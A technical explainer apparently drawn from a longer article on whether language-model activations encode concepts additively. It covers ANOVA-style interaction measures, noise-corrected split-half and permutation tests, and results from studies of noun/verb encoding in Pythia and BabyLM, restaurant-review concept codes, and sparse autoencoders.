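Shai and colleagues tested which code transformers learn by training small ones on sequences from five hidden processes. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and each of the 432 possible combinations of symbols appeared as a single token with an arbitrary number, so nothing in the tokens showed that they had five parts. The joint code would vary in 242 dimensions and the factored code in 10. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint code was predicted to need 135. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

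They then chained the processes so that the symbols emitted by earlier ones changed the rules for later ones. The activations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions. This fits the theory, because the emitted symbols can be recovered from the tokens, and given the tokens, the probabilities for each process remain independent. Correlation between concepts in training data alone therefore does not make an additive code inaccurate.

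A factored code loses information when the text ties the processes together. Suppose the text shows that A and B are in matching states, but not which. The joint code is $(0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)$, while the factored code has $p = q = 0.5$, the same as if the text had shown nothing. To create such ties, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens at random. A token might then be informative about all five processes or about none, and the model could not distinguish the two cases. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They then stayed near that number when noise was low, and gradually expanded when it was high, as the models learned to use the extra information.

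Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored codes, meaning they tend to learn them even when another code would predict better. The early collapse could also happen simply because the ten dimensions provide most of the improvement in prediction and so train first. Counting dimensions is also a coarse test of additivity, because it ignores the last 5% of the variance and so could miss an interaction that accounts for only a few percent.

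### How a layer creates interactions

Even if training favours additive codes, the components of a transformer still produce interactions. The unit in the earlier example that responded only to formal medical text was a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. We can measure the interaction such a unit creates by using one that computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not.

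| $a, b$ | Output | $\mu + \alpha + \beta$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The grand mean is 0.25. The output averages 0.5 when $a = 1$ and 0 when $a = 0$, so the main effect of $a$ is $\pm 0.25$, and $b$ has the same main effect by symmetry. The interaction is also $\pm 0.25$. It therefore accounts for a third of the variation between cells, even though the unit's input, $a + b - 1$, is exactly additive.

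The size of the interaction depends on the unit's threshold. Changing the unit to $\max(0, a+b-0.5)$ gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the interaction drops to about 5% of the variation. With no threshold, $\max(0, a+b)$ equals $a+b$ for these inputs, and the interaction disappears. Many current models use smoother curves than ReLU, but with these too, the effect of a given increase in input depends on the starting point.

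Normalisation is another source. Most transformers rescale each activation before an attention or feedforward component reads it, and scaling to length one, which distorted the parallelogram of cell means earlier, is a simplified version of this step. Suppose one concept sets the first number to $+3$ or $-3$, and a second concept sets the second number to 0 or 4. The lengths are 3 without the second concept and 5 with it, so

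$$(\pm 3, 0) \to (\pm 1, 0), \qquad (\pm 3, 4) \to (\pm 0.6, 0.8).$$

The step between the two levels of the first concept falls from 2 to 1.2 when the second concept is present. Its direction stays the same, so this is the milder kind of interaction. The effect is much smaller when the activation contains a lot else. If the rest of the activation adds 391 to the squared length, the length is 20 without the second concept and about 20.4 with it, so the step shrinks by only 2%.

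Attention multiplies as well. An attention component collects a vector from each earlier position and weights it by that position's relevance. If register affects the weight and domain affects the vector, the product of the weight and the vector enters the residual stream.

### Interactions that the training data do not require

Since layers can create interactions so easily, a network might contain some that its task doesn't require. *Everyone Was Right* tests this with artificial languages in which each word form appears 24 times in each class, in varying contexts. The form, the class, the combination of the two and the context all contribute to the scores of 600 possible next tokens. The researchers varied the strength of these contributions and could set the combination's contribution to zero. They did 37,800 training runs on networks with a single hidden layer of 8 to 256 units, some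 using ReLU and others purely linear.

When the combination of form and class contributes nothing, the correct scores are additive in form and class, and an additive hidden layer would be enough to produce them. The ReLU networks still developed a small interaction. In the widest networks, its median share was 0.56% of the variation due to form, class and their combination. The confidence interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A faulty measure is unlikely to explain this, because the same procedure gave a false alarm only about 6% of the time on simulated activations with no interaction. The linear networks cannot develop an interaction, because each of their hidden activations is a sum of one part for the form, one for the class and one for the context.

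This result need not contradict the argument about the last layer, even though here too the scores are a linear function of the hidden layer. That argument assumes perfect predictions and output vectors that differ in every direction, and the wide networks only came close to the correct probabilities. An interaction can remain within that small error, or in directions that barely affect the scores.

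In languages with an interaction, wider hidden layers represented more of it. Narrow layers lost part of any interaction that needed more directions than they had, which supports the idea that a shortage of dimensions favours additive codes.

The same measure gives 24% for nouns and verbs in Pythia 1.4B, much higher than the half a percent in the artificial-language networks. We cannot subtract one figure from the other to find how much of Pythia's interaction comes from the language it learned, because each of Pythia's many non-linear layers could add to the interaction, and the artificial-language networks have only one such layer.

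### What interactions make possible

Some tasks need an interaction, such as judging whether a phrase is favourable. "Good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Such a phrase is unfavourable when it contains either "bad" or "not", but not both. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR).

A linear readout, such as a linear probe or a model's output layer, cannot compute XOR from additive activations. Let $a = \pm 1$ for good or bad and $b = \pm 1$ for plain or negated. The readout's score is then $c + ap + bq$ for fixed $c$, $p$ and $q$. The scores for "good" and "not bad" add up to $2c$, and so do the scores for "bad" and "not good". No threshold can therefore have both favourable phrases above it and both unfavourable ones below it, because the first total would then be larger than the second.

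An interaction vector $I$ adds the term $ab\,(w \cdot I)$ to the score, where $w$ is the readout's weights. If $I$ points partly outside the plane of the two main effects, the readout can respond to that part alone and solve the task. The ReLU unit in the table provides what is needed, since with $a$ and $b$ coded as 0 or 1,

$$a + b - 2\max(0, a+b-1)$$

equals 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. The interaction in the normalisation example does not help, because it only shortens the first concept's step.

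Neuroscientists call the same property nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines it as an ANOVA interaction effect in a neuron's response and explains that it lets a neural code support a wider range of readouts. It may also matter for behaviour. In recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex during a memory task, the dimensionality that comes with such mixing collapsed on error trials. It is less clear how common strong mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in two brain areas involved in cognitive tasks, with more in the prefrontal area.

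Interactions may also protect information against noise. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) proposes that the brain uses them to transmit information reliably with unreliable neurons, and notes that brain areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. For example, suppose the between-cell variation in a two-by-two design is fixed at 6. If it is divided equally between two perpendicular main effects, the four cell means form a square with sides about 3.5 long. If it is divided equally among those two effects and an interaction perpendicular to both, every pair of cell means is 4 apart, so noise is less likely to make one cell look like another.

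Interactions make a readout generalise less well across registers. With additive activations, a readout that separates medical from legal text in one register separates them by the same margin in the other. In the worked example with three-number activations, the medical-minus-legal difference was $(5, 0, 2)$ in formal text and $(3, 0, -2)$ in casual text. A readout that uses the formal difference as its weights puts the two formal cell means 29 points apart, but the casual ones only 11. The same amount of noise will therefore cause more errors in casual text, and an interaction longer than the domain effect could reverse the readout's classifications.

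## How to test whether activations are additive

A researcher can only estimate the true cell means by averaging over a limited number of texts. The errors in those averages make the interaction look larger than it is, so even perfectly additive activations appear to have one. A test must separate the true interaction from this noise, then rule out other explanations, such as word choice.

### How noise inflates the interaction

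In a two-by-two design, the estimated interaction in the formal medical cell is

$$\hat\gamma = \tfrac14\left(\hat m_{\text{medical, formal}} - \hat m_{\text{medical, casual}} - \hat m_{\text{legal, formal}} + \hat m_{\text{legal, casual}}\right),$$

where hats mark estimates. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total within-cell variance, which is the average squared distance between a text's activation and the true mean of its cell. If each cell has $n$ independent texts, the squared error of a cell mean is $\sigma^2/n$ on average. The squared errors of the four means add up to $4\sigma^2/n$, and the factor of ¼ in front of the bracket divides this by 16. The average squared size of the estimate is therefore

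$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\gamma\rVert^2 = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{4n}.$$

The true squared interaction in the four-cell example was 1.25. If $\sigma^2 = 50$ and $n = 10$, noise alone adds 1.25 and doubles the estimate. The total variance can reach 50 without large differences between the texts, because it is summed over every number in the activation. For example, 4,000 numbers with a variance of 0.0125 each give a total of 50. Averaging the estimates from repeated experiments does not remove this bias, because it is positive every time.

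Noise also adds 1.25 to the squared size of each main effect. The squared sizes rise from 4 to 5.25 for domain, from 1 to 2.25 for register and from 1.25 to 2.5 for the interaction, so the interaction's share of the between-cell variation rises from 20% to 25%. If the concepts were additive, the share would be 14% instead of zero.

Noise inflates the interaction share more in larger designs. With $I$ and $J$ levels, noise adds $(I-1)(J-1)\,\sigma^2/(IJn)$ to the average squared interaction, but only $(I-1)\,\sigma^2/(IJn)$ to the main effect of the factor with $I$ levels. With five registers and eight domains, pure noise would produce an interaction share of about 72%.

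### The split-half estimate

One remedy is to estimate $\sigma^2$ from the spread within cells and subtract the bias. *Everyone Was Right* uses a method that needs no estimate of $\sigma^2$. It randomly divides the observations in each cell into two halves, calculates the interaction separately from each half, and takes the dot product of the two results. Each result is the true interaction plus an error. The errors come from different observations, so they are independent and their product averages to zero:

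$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\gamma_1\cdot\hat\gamma_2\right] = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the true interaction is $(0.5, 0, 1)$ and the two halves give the estimates $(0.9, -0.6, 1.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.5, 1.1)$. The squared lengths of the estimates are 2.61 and 1.50, both too large, while their dot product is 1.20, close to the true squared length of 1.25.

Noise still makes individual estimates vary, and they vary more when it is concentrated in fewer directions. With $\sigma^2 = 50$, ten texts per cell and no true interaction, the dot product from one split has a standard deviation of 0.08 if the noise spreads evenly over 1,000 directions, but 0.8 if it is confined to ten. About half the estimates will be negative when there is no interaction. Averages over layers or models should include these negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back a positive bias.

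*Everyone Was Right* checked the method on 252,000 simulated sets of activations with known components. With 24 observations per cell and a true interaction share of 10%, the median estimate was 10.1%. Raising the variation within cells to 50 times the variation between them barely changed the median. Estimates from small samples were much less precise. In simulations with no interaction, one estimate in twenty exceeded 6.4% with 10 observations per cell, 3.1% with 24, and 0.8% with 100.

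To judge whether an estimate differs from zero, the paper redraws the split 200 times and checks whether the resulting interval excludes zero. All 200 splits reuse the same observations, so their spread is not an ordinary sampling error. The simulations with wide activations support using the interval, because its false-alarm rate in them was close to the intended 5%.

### Permuting the residuals

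A permutation test shows how large an interaction would appear if the concepts were additive. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the additive prediction $\hat\mu + \hat\alpha + \hat\beta$ for each cell.
2. Subtract it from the activation of every text in the cell, leaving one residual vector per text.
3. Shuffle the residuals among all the texts, add them back to the additive predictions, and recalculate the interaction's size.
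4. Repeat step 3, say 999 times, and count how often the shuffled data give an interaction at least as large as the real data.

If this happens $k$ times, the p-value is $(k+1)/1000$. Each residual has to move as a whole vector, because shuffling its numbers separately would destroy the correlations between them and make the noise look more evenly spread than it is. Shuffling the original activations instead of the residuals would mix the main effects into the noise and hide small interactions.

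The test assumes that texts vary in the same way in every cell. If casual texts vary more than formal ones and the cells differ in size, the p-value can be wrong. A matched design, in which a researcher writes every message in both registers, allows a simpler test. Each message then provides one formal-minus-casual difference. Under additivity, these differences have the same average for medical and legal messages, so the researcher only needs to shuffle the labels "medical" and "legal" among the messages.

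The textbook alternative is a multivariate F-test, which compares the interaction with the within-cell variation in every direction at once. This requires inverting the within-cell covariance matrix. Four cells of ten texts provide at most 36 independent directions of within-cell variation, while an activation may have 4,096 dimensions. The estimated variation in the remaining 4,060 directions is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the test is undefined. When texts only slightly outnumber dimensions, the inverse exists but is very unstable.

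Running a separate F-test on each number avoids the inverse, but at a 5% threshold about 205 of 4,096 tests would be positive by chance. Another workaround is to keep only the few directions in which the activations vary most, but this can discard the interaction, which may lie in directions with little variation. The permutation test needs no inverse because it uses only the length of the interaction vector.

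### Predicting new texts and missing cells

Cross-validation tests whether the interaction improves predictions. A researcher sets aside some texts, fits one regression with only the main effects and another that adds the product term, and compares their squared errors on the texts set aside. On average, in a two-by-two design with $n$ training texts per cell, the product term reduces the error by

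$$\lVert\gamma\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{4n}.$$

The product term improves prediction only if the interaction is larger than the noise in its estimate. In tenfold cross-validation with ten texts per cell, each fit uses nine of them. With $\sigma^2 = 50$, the noise term is $50/36 = 1.39$, so the additive regression would predict better on average despite a true interaction of 1.25. With 40 texts per cell, the noise term falls to 0.35 and the regression with the product term predicts better. When there are few texts, better prediction by the additive regression is therefore weak evidence of additivity. The method is useful for continuous factors, such as a rating of formality, where there are no cells to average.

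A stricter version sets aside a whole cell. If the four cell means form a parallelogram, any three of them determine the fourth:

$$m_{\text{medical, formal}} = m_{\text{medical, casual}} + m_{\text{legal, formal}} - m_{\text{legal, casual}}.$$

In the worked example, the right side is $(4.5, 5, -3)$, while the true mean is $(6.5, 5, 1)$. The error, $(2, 0, 4)$, is four times the interaction in that cell. For larger designs, a researcher leaves out one cell, fits the main effects to all the others, and predicts the missing one. The error is then the interaction in that cell multiplied by $IJ/((I-1)(J-1))$, which is 1.43 for five registers and eight domains.

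This prediction error contains the same noise as the interaction, so it needs the same correction. One can calculate the error vector separately on each half of the texts and take the dot product of the two. The result measures how badly an additive description would fail on a combination nobody has collected. Errors in individual cells can also show whether one unusual combination accounts for most of the interaction.

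### Parallel directions and transfer between conditions

Neuroscientists developed two related measures for brain recordings, and researchers now apply them to language models. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defined both in a study of monkeys that had to track, without being told, which of two sets of rules was in force.

The parallelism score measures how similar a concept's direction is across conditions. For domain, we subtract the legal mean from the medical mean in each register and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two differences. With more than two conditions, the score is the average cosine over all pairs of differences. If the cell means are additive, the score is 1.

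The score does not depend on the length of the steps. If the medical-minus-legal step points the same way in both registers but is twice as long in formal text as in informal text, the concepts interact and the score is still 1. In a two-by-two design, calculating the score for the other factor as well detects this interaction, unless all four means lie on one line. When the domain steps are parallel but unequal in length, the four means form a trapezoid, so the register steps cannot be parallel. If both scores are 1 and the means are not all on one line, they form a parallelogram, which means the activations are additive.

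The score depends on the size of the main effect as well as the interaction, so a low score alone does not measure the interaction's size. In the worked example, the interaction is the same for domain and register, but the domain differences have a cosine of 0.57 and the register differences have a cosine of −0.11. Register has the smaller main effect, so the interaction changes the direction of its differences more.

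Noise lowers the score, since random errors point in different directions. Suppose the true difference is $(4, 0, 0)$ in both registers, with $\sigma^2 = 50$ and ten texts per cell. Noise adds 10 to each difference's squared length of 16, so the expected score drops from 1 to about $16/26 = 0.62$. Replacing each squared length in the cosine formula with a split-half dot product corrects this.

Bernardi and colleagues also try every way of matching the conditions on one side of the comparison with those on the other, and report the highest score, to avoid assuming which conditions correspond. In the worked example, matching formal medical with casual legal text, and casual medical with formal legal text, gives differences of $(4, 2, 0)$ and $(4, -2, 0)$ and raises the score from 0.57 to 0.60. A researcher testing whether register changes the encoding of domain knows the correct matching and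 should keep it fixed.

The other measure is cross-condition generalisation. A linear classifier learns to separate medical from legal text using formal examples, and its score is its accuracy on casual text. This directly tests whether a probe transfers, but it is a poor test of additivity. The table shows five arrangements of cell means with very little noise.

| Arrangement | Interaction | Parallelism score for domain | Accuracy on casual text |
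|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with perpendicular effects | No | 1 | 100% |
| Additive, but casual text shifts far towards "legal" | No | 1 | 50% |
| Casual step half as long, with the same midpoint and direction | Yes | 1 | 100% |
| Worked example | Yes | 0.57 | 100% |
| Casual step reversed | Yes | −1 | 0% |

In the second row, the domain step is the same in both registers, but the register effect lies along the same line and moves both casual cells to the "legal" side of the classifier's threshold. Resetting the threshold on casual text restores perfect accuracy. In the worked example, the classifier succeeds because the interaction narrows the gap between the casual cells without reversing it.

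Accuracy well below 50% is more informative. An additive shift can move both classes to the same side of the threshold, but it cannot reverse their order, so if the noise is similar in both classes, the expected accuracy stays at 50% or higher. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports an example. A classifier trained to distinguish left from right using brain activity related to a person's own position on a screen was 32% accurate on activity related to a target the person was not chasing. The paper interprets this as an inverted axis.

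The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same activations. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had LLaMA and Qwen models infer from feedback which of two hidden rule sets applied to four made-up words. In sessions where the models succeeded, a classifier trained on two of the words to identify the rule set was 85% accurate on the other two. But the parallelism score was only 0.495, the cosine of about 60 degrees. The high accuracy is compatible with a substantial interaction, though noise may account for some of the low score.

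The baseline used for significance also matters. Bernardi and colleagues compare their generalisation scores with those of randomly placed condition means. A score above this baseline is evidence of shared structure, but not of additivity. They also ran a test closer to additivity, using simulated data whose eight condition means lay at the corners of a box. This is stricter than additivity, which does not require perpendicular sides. They adjusted the box's sides to match the generalisation scores in the recordings, then measured how well linear classifiers separated every division of the eight conditions into two groups of four. In each brain area, the real recordings allowed better separation than any of the 100 simulations, so the condition means did not form a box even though the recordings generalised well.

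### Texts that create a false interaction

Natural collections rarely contain equal numbers of texts in every cell. Calculating each cell mean first and weighting the cells equally prevents the false interaction that correlated factors can cause, but small cells make the estimate noisier. With cell sizes $n_c$, the bias is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{16}\sum_c \frac{1}{n_c}.$$

For $\sigma^2 = 50$, four cells of 50 texts give a bias of 0.25. The same 200 texts in cells of 90, 10, 10 and 90 give 0.69.

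Requiring enough texts in every cell also narrows what the result applies to. *Everyone Was Right* started with 706,323 words of English text and kept only the 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times both as a noun and as a verb. Its estimate may not hold for words that are nearly always nouns.

Equal cell sizes do not guarantee comparable texts. If the formal medical texts are mostly about cancer and the casual ones about colds, the medical-minus-legal difference will change with register because the subject matter changes. Writing the texts to a common plan, or adding the suspected variable as a factor, reduces this risk.

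Even well-matched texts can have an interaction in their wording. Casual medical text may use "meds", a word rare in formal medical text and in legal text of either register. The average of the tokens' starting vectors would then contain an interaction before the model's first layer processes them. Measuring the interaction in these vectors, at the embedding layer (layer 0), provides a baseline. *Everyone Was Right* compared identical word forms and found interaction shares below 0.9% at layer 0 and from 4.6% to 24.5% in the deepest layers.

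This baseline can be misleading when the researcher reads the activation at a final token that every text shares. The starting vector is then nearly identical in all cells, so the interaction at layer 0 is close to zero regardless of the earlier words. Averaging the starting vectors over the whole text avoids the problem.

Words before the measured position can also contribute to the interaction through attention. To estimate this contribution, *Everyone Was Right* predicted the activation at each word from the activation at the preceding word, using a linear map fitted to other words. It then calculated the interaction in these predictions. In the deepest layer, the predictions accounted for 8% to 21% of the measured interaction. A more flexible, non-linear predictor changed these figures by at most three percentage points.

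### Measurements that mislead

Treating the tokens of one text as independent observations makes most of these tests unreliable. Suppose each cell has ten texts of 200 tokens each. Setting $n = 2{,}000$ in the bias formula gives a negligible bias of 0.006. But if most of the variance of 50 comes from differences between texts, the true bias is close to 1.25, because there are only ten independent texts. Randomly splitting the tokens into halves does not remove this bias, since both halves contain tokens from the same texts and share their errors. Splits, permutations and cross-validation folds should therefore keep all tokens from a text together, along with any other texts from the same template or source document.

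A few very large dimensions can dominate a squared length. They also concentrate noise in a few directions, which makes the split-half estimate less precise. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation over all texts prevents both problems. The divisor has to be the same in every cell, because dividing each cell by its own standard deviations can create an interaction. In *Everyone Was Right*, standardising changed estimates of overlap far more than interaction shares. For example, in Pythia 1.4B, the fraction of the word effect lying along the noun–verb direction fell from 2.3% to 0.55%. Reporting results with and without standardising shows how much they depend on it.

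Reducing each activation to one probe score can hide most of an interaction. In the worked example, a probe along the domain direction measures only the first number. For that number, the squared domain effect is 4 and the squared interaction is 0.25, so the interaction's share appears to be 6% instead of 20%. Converting the probe score into a probability can also create an interaction that the activations lack, because the conversion is non-linear.

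The result also depends on the choice of probe, because different methods can find different directions for the same concept, as Naowarat and colleagues found for gender in BERT. They used separate data for finding the directions, training the classifier and measuring its accuracy. Any test that uses an estimated direction needs the same separation. The erasure method LEACE guarantees that a linear classifier can recover no information about a concept from the data used to fit LEACE, but in their tests on HuBERT, a speech model, some was still recoverable from new data.

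Finally, a significant interaction may be too small to matter, because with enough texts a test will detect even a tiny departure from additivity, such as the half a percent in the small ReLU networks trained on additive languages. A non-significant result from ten texts per cell may still be compatible with a large interaction. In both cases, an interval for the interaction share is more useful than a p-value. To get one, a researcher can split the texts into halves and then repeatedly resample with replacement within each half. Resampling before splitting could put copies of one text in both halves and bring back the bias.

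### A short procedure

1. Collect or write independent texts for every combination of levels, with equal numbers in each cell. The simulations above suggest at least 24 per cell, and closer to 100 for detecting interaction shares of a few percent.
2. Record one activation per text at several layers, either at a comparable token position or averaged over the text. Average the text's starting vectors as a baseline.
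3. Divide each number by its standard deviation over all texts, and keep an unscaled copy.
4. Split the texts in each cell into halves. Calculate both main effects and the interaction in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates of each, averaged over cells. Repeat with about 200 splits and average the results.
5. Divide the interaction by the sum of the main effects and the interaction. This share of the between-cell variation is the main figure to report, with an interval and the corresponding share at layer 0.
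6. Add the within-cell variance to the denominator and report that share as well. In the worked example with $\sigma^2 = 50$, the two figures are 20% and 2.2%.
7. Permute the residuals to test whether the interaction could be noise, and predict each cell from the others to find where the additive description fails.
8. List the levels of each factor and the squared size of every term. Adding a very different domain, such as computer code, can enlarge the domain effect and lower the interaction's share, even if the interaction between the original cells is unchanged.

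## How much of the variation is interaction

Published estimates of the interaction's size range from about 1% to about 25%, but they are fractions of different totals. The total can be the variation between cell means, all the variation among individual texts or tokens, or the error that an additive description leaves. Three studies from 2026 used different totals, and converting their figures to the same totals removes some of the disagreement.

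### Words used as nouns and as verbs

The main experiment in *Everyone Was Right* compares 78 word forms, such as "walk", as nouns and as verbs. A second comparison uses 49 nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects of a verb. The paper treats "walk" and "walking" as separate words, so each word has the same spelling in both classes. A typical word occurs 15 to 19 times in each class.

They recorded activations at these words in three sizes of Pythia and three sizes of OPT-BabyLM, a family of models trained on much less text, of a kind available to children. The table shows the interaction at the deepest layer as a share of each of two totals.

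| Model | Noun or verb: share between cells | Noun or verb: share of all token variation | Subject or object: share between cells | Subject or object: share of all token variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 10% | 4.2% | 5% | 1.9% |
| BabyLM 350M | 12% | 4.7% | 6% | 2.2% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 10% | 3.2% | 7% | 1.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 23% | 7.5% | 9% | 3.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 24% | 7.6% | 9% | 2.9% |
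| Pythia 1.4B | 24% | 6.8% | 9% | 2.8% |

Only the second total includes the effect of a word's context, which makes up 56% to 72% of the variation among tokens.

Both totals include the differences between words. With 78 words and only two classes, these differences make up 66% to 85% of the variation between cells, so the interaction looks small beside them. Someone who wants to know what changes when a word becomes a verb can leave them out. Let $\beta$ be the main effect of "noun" and $\gamma_i$ the interaction for word $i$ as a noun. The word's noun-minus-verb difference is then $2(\beta + \gamma_i)$. Because the $\gamma_i$ average to zero over the words, the typical cosine between the differences for two words is about

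$$\frac{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{avg}\lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2}.$$

In Pythia 1.4B, the class effect accounts for 8.6% of the between-cell variation and the interaction for 24.2%. The cosine is therefore about 0.26 (75 degrees), compared with about 0.43 (65 degrees) in the smallest BabyLM model. Across the six models, the interaction accounts for between 57% and 75% of the noun–verb differences alone. A single "verb direction" thus describes the average word much better than it describes any particular word, even though the interaction is less than 8% of all token variation.

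The noun–verb interaction is about twice as large in Pythia as in BabyLM models with activations of the same length, while model size within a family matters little. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the BabyLM models on about 3 billion, from 20 passes through 100 million words. More text may let a model learn more about particular combinations. But the families also differ in the kind of text and in how they split it into tokens, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of quantity.

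The interaction is nearly absent at layer 0 but present in the model's next-token scores. When the final matrix turns activations into these scores, the interaction's share of the between-cell variation changes by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in Pythia 1.4B it stays at about 25%. The interaction therefore does not lie mainly in directions that barely affect the scores.

### What the interaction contains

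The word effects are close to perpendicular to the class effect. In both comparisons and all six models, less than 0.7% of the squared length of the word effects lies along the class direction, though this is 4 to 13 times what a random direction would give.

Between 11% and 24% of the noun–verb interaction lies in the space spanned by the main effects (the word and class directions), compared with 2% to 6% for a random space of the same size. For subjects and objects, the figure is 7% to 18%. As in the worked example, the part of the interaction along the class direction makes the noun–verb step longer in some cases and shorter in others. But at least three quarters of the interaction lies outside the main effects' directions, so a change in the length of a shared step cannot explain most of it.

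The researchers then tested whether a classifier could distinguish nouns from verbs without the shared class direction. In the largest model of each family, they removed that direction from every activation. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each word, for example to distinguish the noun uses of "walk" from its verb uses, and scored it on held-out uses. Because each probe was fitted to a single word, it could not rely on differences between words. Noun and verb uses were equal in number, so guessing would score 50%.

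The probes were 90% accurate in BabyLM 1.3B and 94% accurate in Pythia 1.4B. For subjects and objects, they reached 80% and 84%. With the labels shuffled within each word, accuracy fell to 50–52%. Probes can be highly accurate even when the interaction is small, because they need only a difference that is consistent across uses of a word.

### Context or a word-specific code

The paper removes the word effect and the class direction from the activations and calls the remainder the interaction. But that remainder also includes most of the effect of the surrounding sentence. Suppose a model only added one vector for the current word and one for the preceding word. If the noun "walk" usually follows "a", the noun "show" usually follows "the", and both verbs follow "to", the noun–verb difference would be "a" minus "to" for "walk" and "the" minus "to" for "show". The cell means would show an interaction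 that the probe could use, even though the model would have no special code for "walk" as a noun.

Most of the interaction is unlikely to be simple carry-over from the preceding word. The prediction from that word's activation, described earlier, accounts for at most about a fifth of the interaction in the deepest layer. In the BabyLM models, it accounts for up to 44% a quarter of the way through the layers, and less in deeper layers. Predictions that belong to other words account for essentially none. The activations at the preceding word also have an interaction, but it is smaller relative to the whole activation and does not grow with depth, whereas the interaction at the word itself does.

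Context could still contribute through attention. At a word's position, attention collects information from all earlier positions, and what it collects can depend on the word. A linear map from the preceding activation cannot predict this, so under the control it counts as part of the word's effect even when the information comes from the context.

The control also applies to the averaged interaction, not the probe. In English, the preceding word often reveals a word's part of speech, as in "to walk" and "a walk". Running the same probe on the preceding word's activations would show how much of the 94% could come from context alone.

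Word meaning may also cause interaction. The verb "book" differs greatly in meaning from the noun, and a model that represents the two meanings differently will have an interaction between word and part of speech. This interaction is genuine, because the cell means depart from the sum of the main effects, but it would reflect the meanings of particular words more than how the model encodes parts of speech in general.

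### Four attributes of a restaurant review

Register and domain are more like attributes of a whole text than like the identity of a single word. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) uses restaurant reviews labelled for four attributes: sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. Cuisine has five levels and the others have two each, which gives 40 combinations in equal proportions. A language model with fixed weights processes each review, and small trained networks compress the model's average activation into a "concept code" of 128 numbers, 32 for each attribute. A second model learns to generate reviews from these codes.

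Bing and Shao predicted each review's code by adding one average offset per attribute to the grand mean. This additive prediction explained 31.7%, 38.3% and 47.6% of the variation in the codes of three models. Some of the remaining variation is within cells, between reviews that share all four attributes. No rule based on those attributes can predict it, so not all of the remainder is interaction.

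Bing and Shao also report the typical spread of the codes within a combination and between the averages of different combinations. Squaring these standard deviations gives a rough ceiling on what the attributes can explain. For GPT-2 Medium it is

$$\frac{0.33^2}{0.33^2 + 0.43^2} \approx 37\%.$$

| Model | Spread within combinations | Spread between combinations | Approximate ceiling | Additive prediction |
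|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.42 | 0.29 | 32% | 31.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.43 | 0.33 | 37% | 38.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 47.6% |

The additive prediction comes within about three points of the ceiling in every model, so most of the variation it leaves unexplained is among reviews with the same attributes. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the 2.4-point gap would make interaction about 5% of the variation between combinations.

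This estimate is too coarse to measure a small interaction. In GPT-2 Medium, the additive prediction exceeds its estimated ceiling, which is impossible for the true values. Rounding alone could move LLaMA's ceiling by two points either way. The reported spreads are also averages over the 128 numbers of the code, and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. If differences between combinations are concentrated in a few of those numbers, the true ceiling could be higher, and interaction could account for more of the variation.

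Bing and Shao reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, which fails. They show that the four attributes are statistically independent in the data, and infer that what the additive prediction misses cannot be interaction between attributes. But attributes with independent labels can still interact in how the model encodes them. In the worked example, register and domain interacted even though their four cells were perfectly balanced.

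They also tried adding an explicit interaction term, with up to 24 directions, to the formula that turns requested attributes into a code. They trained on half of the 40 combinations. They then generated reviews from these codes and used other classifiers to judge whether each review had the requested attributes.

| Model | Combinations | Without the added term | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
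| GPT-2 Medium | In training | 78.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Withheld | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | In training | 86.9% | 83.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | Withheld | 69.5% | 60.2% |

The added term never improved predictions, and it did the most harm on withheld combinations, as expected if it fits peculiarities of the training combinations. This is weaker evidence for additivity than it looks, because the predictor without the term is a small neural network with a non-linear hidden layer, which can also represent interactions.

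The code is also a trained summary of the activations. During its training, each block of 32 numbers had to identify one attribute, and a penalty discouraged blocks for different attributes from pointing the same way. The code could therefore be nearly additive even if the activations from which the networks compute it are not.

### Products of autoencoder features

The first two studies chose their concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of features from the activations themselves. Its encoder turns an activation into thousands of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation as

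$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its learned vector. The decoder is additive. Whenever feature $i$ has the value $z_i$, it contributes the same vector, regardless of which other features are active.

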